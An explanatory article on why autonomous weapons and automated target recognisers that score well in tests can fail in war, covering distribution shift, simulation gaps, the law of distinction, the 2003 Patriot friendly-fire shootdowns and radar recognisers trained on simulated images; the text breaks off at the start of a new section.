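# Making autonomous weapons robust to real battlefields: engineering methods, their guarantees and their limits

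## Why performance in tests may not carry over to battle

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on enemy radar emissions, dates from the late 1980s, and its tracking rule is simple enough that engineers can predict what it will do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these older weapons from newer ones that depend on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. It counts the Russian Lancet, an attack drone widely used in Ukraine that reportedly can pick out its own target, among the newer ones.

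*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception software identifies objects such as trucks and people in the sensor data, planning software chooses a course of action, and controllers carry it out. Developers test the steps and the whole chain in simulation and on ranges. The weapon is then used in a place that neither the simulation nor the range reproduced.

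### How a recogniser learns and what its score measures

The perception step in a weapon often includes automatic target recognition, software that assigns objects in sensor data to classes, such as types of vehicle. To build a learned recogniser, developers collect images and have people label each one with the right class. The recogniser is usually a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns an image into one score per class. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images, measures how far its scores are from the labels, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developers try the network on a test set, images they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these images it classifies correctly.

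A test on images from a distribution $P$ estimates $\Pr_P[f(x) \neq y]$, the chance that the network assigns one more image $x$ from $P$ a class $f(x)$ other than its true class $y$. A commander wants to know $\Pr_Q[f(x) \neq y]$, where $Q$ is the distribution of images the sensor will record in the field. Testing on more images from $P$ gives a more precise estimate of the first probability, but not of the second. Developers often use the first as an estimate of the second by assuming that $P$ and $Q$ are the same, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

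Work on radar images shows how badly the assumption can fail. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles on which networks now score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The training and test images share so much of their background that a network can identify most of the vehicles from the ground alone.

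This result shows only that a network could use the background, but a second experiment comes closer to showing that networks do. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network scored 96.8% on the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicle alone, the score on new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but even without it the network misidentified more than two thirds of the vehicles in new scenes.

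Recognisers are least accurate on objects that the training set covers poorly. A standard recogniser must assign every image to one of its classes. In one of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training images from the same viewing angle as the test, but a few did not. Accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle, and the network assigned most of their images to the better-covered types. The vehicles were all civilian, so applying the result to military targets is an extrapolation, but a recogniser trained on many images of enemy armoured vehicles and few of local farm machinery might well classify the farm machinery as armoured vehicles.

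### Four kinds of distribution shift

Robustness is the degree to which a system's performance holds when conditions differ from those in training and testing. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used and the data the system receives in use. It helps to identify which part of the relation between images and labels has changed, because a safeguard that works against one kind of shift can be useless against another.

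In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes but their meaning, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Snow is the obvious battlefield example, since a tank under snow is still a tank. *SnowyLane* (2025) describes lane detectors that were trained on summer roads and did markedly worse in winter, when the white roadside posts that had stood out against green verges vanished against snow. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) measured the effect under tighter control, using simulated drone flights over cities. The same frames were rendered again with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves, so that only the season and weather differed. For drone detectors that had never trained on such weather, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false alarms hardly changed. Falling leaves had roughly the opposite effect, raising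 false alarms but hardly changing misses. For a weapon, the direction of the error matters as much as its size, because a miss lets a target escape while a false alarm may kill a bystander. The snow result is weak evidence that snow would not endanger bystanders, because the snow was synthetic and the detectors' only class was "drone", so they had no civilian class to confuse it with.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of appearances within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "prior probability shift" as another name for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser marks 90% of fighters as targets and has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly marks 5% of civilians. In a test with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, it marks 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about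 95% of its marks are right. In a town with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it marks 9 fighters and about 50 civilians. Its error rates have not changed, but about 85% of the people it marks are now civilians.

In a concept shift, the images stay the same but their meaning changes, so $p(x)$ stays fixed while $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose an armed group starts to carry ammunition in ordinary pickup trucks. The trucks look the same as before, but some of them are now military objectives, and they become civilian objects again when the group gives them up. This kind of shift is hard to detect with a monitor that flags unusual inputs, because the inputs are not unusual. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also show that the textbook definition fails when training data and field data do not cover the same range of inputs. For a type of vehicle that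 never appeared in training, there is no old $p(y \mid x)$ to compare with the new one. War produces many such inputs. They belong to open-world variation, which includes kinds of objects, events and behaviour that nobody listed in advance.

Adversarial shift differs from the other kinds because somebody causes it deliberately to make the system fail. An inflatable decoy tank is a lawful example. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the law on the conduct of hostilities, lists camouflage and decoys as permitted ruses. It forbids feigning civilian status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy, though some combatants may do so anyway. Even traditional camouflage can make a detector much less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of 15 types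 of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on vehicles under branches, netting or special paint and covers. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both finding objects and naming them correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Most of the test pictures were close-ups with the vehicle in plain view, and the detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another.

Battlefield conditions seldom change one at a time. A winter offensive changes both the look of the ground and the proportion of soldiers in the streets, so a test that varies only the weather doesn't measure the effect of the two changes together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* acknowledges the criticism that methods which assume a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks.

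### Gaps in perception, planning and control

So far the trouble has been with seeing. A weapon also has to decide and move, and developers train and test much of that in simulation, where a crash costs nothing. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance in the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write it as

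$$G = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that turns what the system has observed into actions, and $J$ is the total reward the policy can expect to earn. They keep this apart from the difference between the two environments themselves. No simulator reproduces the world exactly, and it need not, provided that the policy tolerates the differences.

*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the TIAMAT research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, groups the differences between simulation and reality by the step they affect. In perception, a robot misreads a road sign because its colour or shape differs from the simulated version. In planning, a robot that found good routes through a simple virtual world cannot find another when it meets an unexpected barrier. In control, a four-legged robot that ran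 smoothly in simulation loses its footing in mud.

A drone can therefore recognise its target and still miss it. Suppose its recogniser picks the right vehicle out of a row, but its controller learned to fly in a simulator that, like most, did not model the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under load, by an amount that depends on temperature and age, so the motors deliver less force than they did in the simulator. Turbulence, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the effects that simplified models cannot fully capture, can add to the error, and the drone may hit the next vehicle in the row. A recognition test would not reveal this problem, even if the drone scored perfectly.

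Training in simulation rewards whatever works in the simulator, so a policy can come to depend on the simulator's mistakes, and its excellent results then partly reflect those mistakes. Simulated people are a weak point because they tend to be simple agents with fixed patterns of movement and basic reactions, whereas real civilians under fire may freeze or run back for a child. The scoring may also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "objective gap" for cases where simulated success is not real success, such as when a robot earns credit for pushing a part to the right depth although the part would not hold. A military simulator would have the same problem if it counted every hit on a hostile vehicle as a success and included no passers-by.

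*Physical AI* adds that a gap, whatever its origin, grows in closed loop, where each action determines what the system observes next. A small steering error gives the camera a slightly unfamiliar view, the recogniser does a little worse on it, and the planner then acts on the worse result. Testing the recogniser on a fixed set of photographs cannot reveal this growth, because the recogniser's output does not affect which photograph comes next.

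### Why war is harder than driving

Self-driving cars and warehouse robots also face snow, odd objects and imperfect simulators. Their makers have partly controlled many of these problems, in part by choosing where and when the machines operate. A taxi company can keep its driverless cars to a few mapped districts and park them in a blizzard. An army can likewise set an operating envelope, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions for which a system has been shown to work and is authorised, but its enemy has good reason to fight outside that envelope.

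Data are also scarce. Stein and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had 24 training images per vehicle type. For three of the seven vehicle types in their camouflage test, they could find no usable pictures under multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several sorts of sensor. They then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to ordinary photographs and trained the detector on the results. This brought the overall score back up from 56.8 to 69.9. On multi-spectral camouflage, however, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because the editing model's training had included very few examples of it. The score recovered only after the researchers tuned that model on a few real examples. Synthetic data are much less help when an enemy tries something new, because producing them depends on knowledge that somebody already has.

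Peacetime testing can also fit a weapon too closely to the places where it is tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but try it out only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment after a field trial fits the system more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing. This is ordinary overfitting, and there is no reason to think military software is immune to it. In war, the enemy also watches what the weapon attacks and ignores, and adapts its behaviour in response, which pedestrians do much less with self-driving cars.

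What seems to me to matter most gets less attention: in war the truth on the ground often never comes back to the developers.

After an air strike, an army may be unable to check what its weapon hit, because the site may lie behind enemy lines and a drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera. A carmaker, by contrast, hears about most serious crashes because the police, insurers and injured people report them. The army can therefore record a strike on the wrong vehicle as a success. If it trains the next version of the weapon on its own records, that version can learn the same mistake.

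*Known Unknowns*, a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021), concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways nobody can anticipate. This is a fair conclusion about individual failures, but tests can still estimate how often a system fails under stated conditions, as long as those conditions recur. Soldiers can guard only against errors they know about. Popular Science's article on the report, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If that error never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until after it had fired.

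### The rule of distinction

The law of war makes these errors more than a technical matter. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I states the basic rule, and the articles around it fill in the detail:

- Article 50 defines civilians and adds a presumption: in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.
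- Article 52 limits attacks on objects to those that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. In case of doubt, a house, school or place of worship counts as civilian.
- Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and requires them to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be a military one.

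Article 41 prohibits attacking enemy fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

By June 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Several of these states build or use autonomous weapons, but the treaty's core rules bind them even though they have not joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states.

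The Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but a network that reports the most likely class will report "fighter" at a score of 51%, even though that score leaves considerable doubt. Designers can require a higher score before the weapon acts, but the Protocol doesn't specify one. The score also depends on the training data, so after a distribution shift the network can give a wrong answer a high score.

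### Recognising an object, judging its status, weighing the attack

Automated discrimination, in which a machine sorts lawful targets from protected people and objects, is different from target recognition, though advertising and public debate often treat them as the same. For example, a recogniser on a drone can label a truck stopped at a crossroads "pickup", and a test can check whether the label is correct. Accuracy figures such as MSTAR's 99% describe this recognition task. Even recognition is hard. Popular Science recounts a 2020 presentation in which a sensor company's executive praised software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video showed a person walking through a car park and a tree marked as identical targets.

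Whether the truck is a lawful target depends on how it is used and what destroying it would achieve now. It may have carried mortar shells yesterday and be carrying a family today, yet look the same to a camera. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is harder still. A civilian loses protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and Diakonia's *Principle of distinction*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, sets out three conditions for that. The act must be likely to cause harm above a certain threshold, must cause that harm directly, and must be intended to support one side to the detriment of the other. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep, and an image of him does not show his purpose.

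An object's type sometimes nearly settles whether it is a lawful target. A tank is a military objective by its nature, and a weapon that attacks only tanks, in open country with no civilians nearby, can work with much simpler software than one that attacks pickups in a town. This is the best case for automated discrimination, and a serious one. It still depends on the recogniser telling a tank from a bulldozer in the local light and mud, and on someone noticing when the crew has climbed out to surrender.

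An attack must also be proportionate. Even against a lawful target, Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply that rule to the truck at the crossroads, someone has to estimate who is in the houses behind it, what the warhead would do to those houses, and how much losing the truck would matter to the enemy's plans that day. The image contains little of this information, so all of these judgments remain to be made even if the truck is correctly labelled a "pickup".

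## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Even a weapon that uses no machine learning can do well in tests and fail in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot classified what its radar detected by rules that people had written into its computer. It had to sort objects in sensor data into things to shoot and things to leave alone, and automated discrimination requires the same kind of sorting. Legally, the shootdowns were not failures of distinction, because that rule protects civilians rather than an army's own pilots.

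### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where operators watch symbols on a screen. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". Software compares the track's speed, altitude and path with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and other classes. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, adds that the software considers where the track began and whether it follows the airspace rules for friendly flights. The battery can also use "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which it sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically.

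The criteria are secret, but a rule of this type might classify as a missile anything that descends towards the battery above a certain speed and gives no IFF reply. Narrow limits would miss a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected or arrives from an odd angle, but wide limits would also include some aircraft. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss describes criteria programmed into the computer, although Bode and Watts write that Patriot's algorithm was "trained on a data set", which suggests machine learning.

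The U.S. Army (2016) field manual for Patriot lists separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic). In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Almost nothing friendly flies as high as Safeguard's targets, but Patriot covers lower airspace, where aircraft of all kinds fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

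Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an interception, so crews switched the Patriot to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles, and again in 2003.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was the second of a pair and was keeping to the published approach speed and height. The pilot had just begun to descend.

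A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The crew's screen showed it as such a missile, heading directly towards them. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

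Several things that should have identified the Tornado as friendly were missing. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had silenced both modes.

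The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The board judged that if the crew had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

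### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned its launchers to "ready".

Ten days later, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south near Karbala, in central Iraq, after bombing targets in Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US Navy, an E-3 radar surveillance aircraft was tracking the pair and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown, and nobody had matched its tracks to the E-3's. Patriot then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.

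The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. But batteries that use the same classification rules can make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

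The tactical director, the officer in charge at the centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director meant only to prepare. However, the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. Keeping the launchers on standby had been a safeguard against automatic fire, and the order removed it. Within seconds of the launchers becoming ready, the system fired two missiles, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the Post's account, the centre ordered the launch. The order did have that effect, but on Hawley's account the director did not intend it.

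The sources disagree about what Patriot had misclassified. CNA writes that it was the aircraft itself. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false missile track where nothing was flying, and the interceptor, using its own seeker to search for a missile, homed in on the F/A-18. Robert Riggs, a CBS-11 News reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles (2004). But Bode and Watts quote him as saying that crews saw both misidentified aircraft and tracks where nothing was flying, so his evidence does not settle the dispute. The difference matters to engineers because tighter rules for telling jets from missiles would not remove a false track that interference had made to look exactly like a missile.

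### A missile raid's rules in a sky full of friends

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance. In the 30 days of the campaign, it counted some 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft) and 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, all of which threatened areas Patriot was defending. It gave the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles as 4,000 to 1, though its counts work out to about 4,600 to 1. The Army documented 23 Iraqi launches in all, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), an article on Military.com. That count would still mean about 1,800 friendly flights per missile.

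Patriot's wide criteria and quick-firing procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which a fast track descending near a battery is probably a missile and a crew that waits may be hit. In Iraq, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, only against ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, yet its radars tracked thousands of friendly aircraft descending towards their bases. Because of this label shift, rules that had been reasonable for a raid produced the wrong balance of errors. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, although that amounts to only about one shooting for every 20,000 sorties.

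The British board blamed the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. The programmers had written them to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This is a sound criticism of the rules used in 2003, but it is less useful as a general remedy because it depends on knowing which missiles the enemy has. Tighter criteria would be more likely to miss an unexpected one.

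IFF had a similar weakness. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence may only mean a broken transponder. The computer nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as a sign that a track was hostile. If 1% of the coalition's flights had a faulty transponder, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, many times the number of Iraqi missiles. The task force found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Pentagon had certainly known that Mode 4 needed work. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all the US services, cites a November 2001 directive to strengthen Mode 4 procedures and capabilities.

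Tests against missiles alone would have exposed little of this. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote in its fiscal 2005 assessment that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that load the real equipment with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". A range test with one target missile and no aircraft nearby can show that Patriot hits missiles, but it provides very little evidence of how often Patriot would mistake a jet for a missile.

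### Automation bias and the crews' training

The Army had encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks one would otherwise make. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to the specific threats from Iraq or to recognising false alarms. Crews that practise only on real attacks learn to assume that every missile symbol is a missile. According to Hawley, the Army's own inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking.

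Trust in Patriot went back to the 1991 Gulf War. Official figures credited it with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional inquiry cited by Bode and Watts put the share at under 9%. The figures differed partly because the official method could count a success when an interceptor exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless cut its crews' training and experience after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado in 2003.

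The general responsible for air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's pessimistic answer is that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew leaves an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

Automation bias explains the shooting of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, no IFF response and almost no outside information, so they had little to check the computer against. In the F/A-18 case, the friendly identification was available, but CNA found that the operator had not been monitoring it and did not examine the track before giving the order.

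### Were the crews and links to blame?

One can read both cases as failures outside the software. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, gives Central Command's finding that a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. In the second shooting, ten days later, a friendly radar aircraft had correctly identified the F/A-18s, and better data links, or an operator who looked, would probably have saved White. CNA also cites the commanders' planning decision not to set up corridors for aircraft to return safely to base.

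The British board named the software's classification criteria as a contributory factor, alongside the missing communications links and the transponder. Each shooting needed several conditions at once. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and so would criteria that did not match a jet descending to its base. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

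As far as the board's account shows, the computer in the Tornado's case had no bug and applied its criteria as programmed to a flight profile that met them. The case is therefore a failure of robustness. Broken transponders, missing codes and late equipment are ordinary in the first days of a war, and a system that needs working transponders, the right codes and all its equipment to be safe is safe in fewer conditions than its users supposed. Fixing the classifier alone would not be enough, because Patriot's safety depended on the radar, the rules, the links and the crew together. For the same reason, a test of the rules alone could not have shown that the system was safe.

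Bode and Watts report that the Army knew before the war that track classification was unreliable, but kept promising that a technical fix was close instead of telling the operators about the weakness. The crews then took the blame for trusting the system. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment unfair hindsight, and Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

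### What changed afterwards

In the strictest change, made immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the order protected friendly aircraft largely by taking Patriot out of action. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

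The British board recommended research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said this work was under way.

The Defense Science Board's task force called for safe return corridors, fixes to the Mode 4 problems, better data sharing between air-defence systems, and more control for Patriot's operators, supported by new software, displays and training. More control would not have been enough by itself, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire themselves. Operators also need time and a source of information other than the computer they are checking. Bode and Watts warn that operators can also err by disregarding correct data from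 their own system, as the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The Army adopted only some of the recommended changes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better identifies and classifies tracks and matches them across sensors. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to engagement decisions and teaching crews to question a classification. But training was not much longer, and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The task force had also counted on a successor, MEADS, whose three radars per battery and links to other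 systems would give crews a fuller picture, but DOT&E reported in fiscal 2012 that the Pentagon had decided not to field it.

The same confusion has since occurred at sea, with a different weapon system. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on US Navy jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the ship destroyed one F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, without killing anyone. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of these missiles at the Navy in the preceding months. Someone radioed the ship to stop shooting, and the officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first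 report of the engagement.

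## Recognising vehicles in radar images after training on simulated ones

Unlike Patriot, whose rules people wrote, a learned recogniser gets its rules from images. An army with few images of enemy vehicles may have to train one on simulated images instead. For vehicles in radar images, researchers have an unusually good way to measure how much performance this loses. They train a network on simulated images of ten vehicles, test it on real images of the same ten, and compare its score with that of a network trained on real images.

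### What a radar image shows

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite by sending out pulses as it passes a scene. An echo's travel time gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and a small change in the echo's frequency, caused by the radar's motion, gives the object's position along the flight path. A computer combines hundreds or thousands of echoes into one image, as sharp as if the antenna had been as long as the stretch of flight over which the echoes were collected. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal stands out strongly in the images.

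In a radar image, a vehicle is a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The bright points are plates and corners that reflect the pulse straight back to the radar. The radar that made the MSTAR images could separate points about 0.3 metres apart, so it could distinguish only about 23 points along a seven-metre tank. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small change in viewing angle can change which points dominate. Shaya measured how viewing angle affects recognition of 40 types of civilian vehicle, keeping the number of training images constant. When the radar's downward angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, networks identified 57% of the vehicles on average. When it differed by 45 degrees, they identified 26%.

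### Why labelled images are scarce

A training set therefore needs images of every vehicle from all sides and several heights. The image also changes with the radar, the ground, the direction of the turret and whether the crew has strapped a fuel barrel to the back. Nobody can collect real images of all these combinations, especially of enemy tanks.

Collecting and labelling real radar images takes a lot of labour, even when the vehicles can be hired. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight people spent six months recording 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Fourteen labellers and two inspectors then took about four months to label the images. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that it counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

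Most research still relies on the MSTAR dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA collected in the 1990s. Its ten standard classes are two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four other armoured vehicles for troops or scouts, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers usually train on 3,671 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test on 3,203 taken from 15 degrees. Most of the test images show the same vehicles in the same places as the training images, which helps to explain scores of 99%.

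SAMPLE, which the same laboratory released in 2019, pairs about 1,300 real images with simulated ones. It also has ten classes, five of them shared with MSTAR. An article from a US defence information centre, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, argues that careful settings and faithful computer models can narrow the gap between the two kinds of image. SAMPLE's makers modelled the actual vehicles that the radar had recorded and adjusted the details using notes and photographs from the day. They also shifted each real image until the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one. An army training a recogniser for an enemy's vehicles will not have such information.

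### From almost 95% to 66%

The simplest method is to train an ordinary network on simulated images and use it unchanged. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 65% for an early attempt that classified ships rather than vehicles. An ordinary network trained on SAMPLE's simulated vehicles reached 64%.

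In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) added several standard ways of stopping a network from memorising its training images, such as adding random noise to the images and switching off random parts of the network during training. By also averaging the answers of several networks, they reached almost 95% accuracy on SAMPLE's real images without using any real images in training.

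Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, repeated the training but made the test slightly harder. They moved the vehicles back to their original, uncentred positions and added real images of other T-72s and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles with different equipment. The best single network had scored 91% on the original test. On the new one, the best scored 49%, or 66% if the researchers also shifted the training images by a few pixels at random. Comparing "almost 95%" with 66% slightly overstates the fall, because the first figure comes from averaged networks and the second from single networks. The method that scored 66% had scored 89.5% on the original test, a like-for-like fall of about 23 points.

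Even this test was lenient, because most of the simulated vehicles still matched the real ones. The researchers therefore built a new training set from computer models found on the internet, and tested on MSTAR vehicles seen from all sides. The simulated vehicles had predictable errors, such as a truck that was 40 centimetres too long and lacked its front winch, and a wooden log on the back of the anti-aircraft gun that was simulated as metal. The best of the earlier methods now scored 27%, or 54% with random shifts. Every network had learned its simulated images well, so a developer with no real images to test on would have had no warning of these low scores.

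Simulation does not account for all of this loss, because networks trained on real images of one vehicle can also lose accuracy on another of the same type. Camus and colleagues also trained networks on real MSTAR images of one T-72 and tested them on other T-72s. Accuracy fell from 93% to 72%, and for the BMP-2 it fell from 80% to 68%. The experiment covered only these two types.

### Correcting the images or varying them

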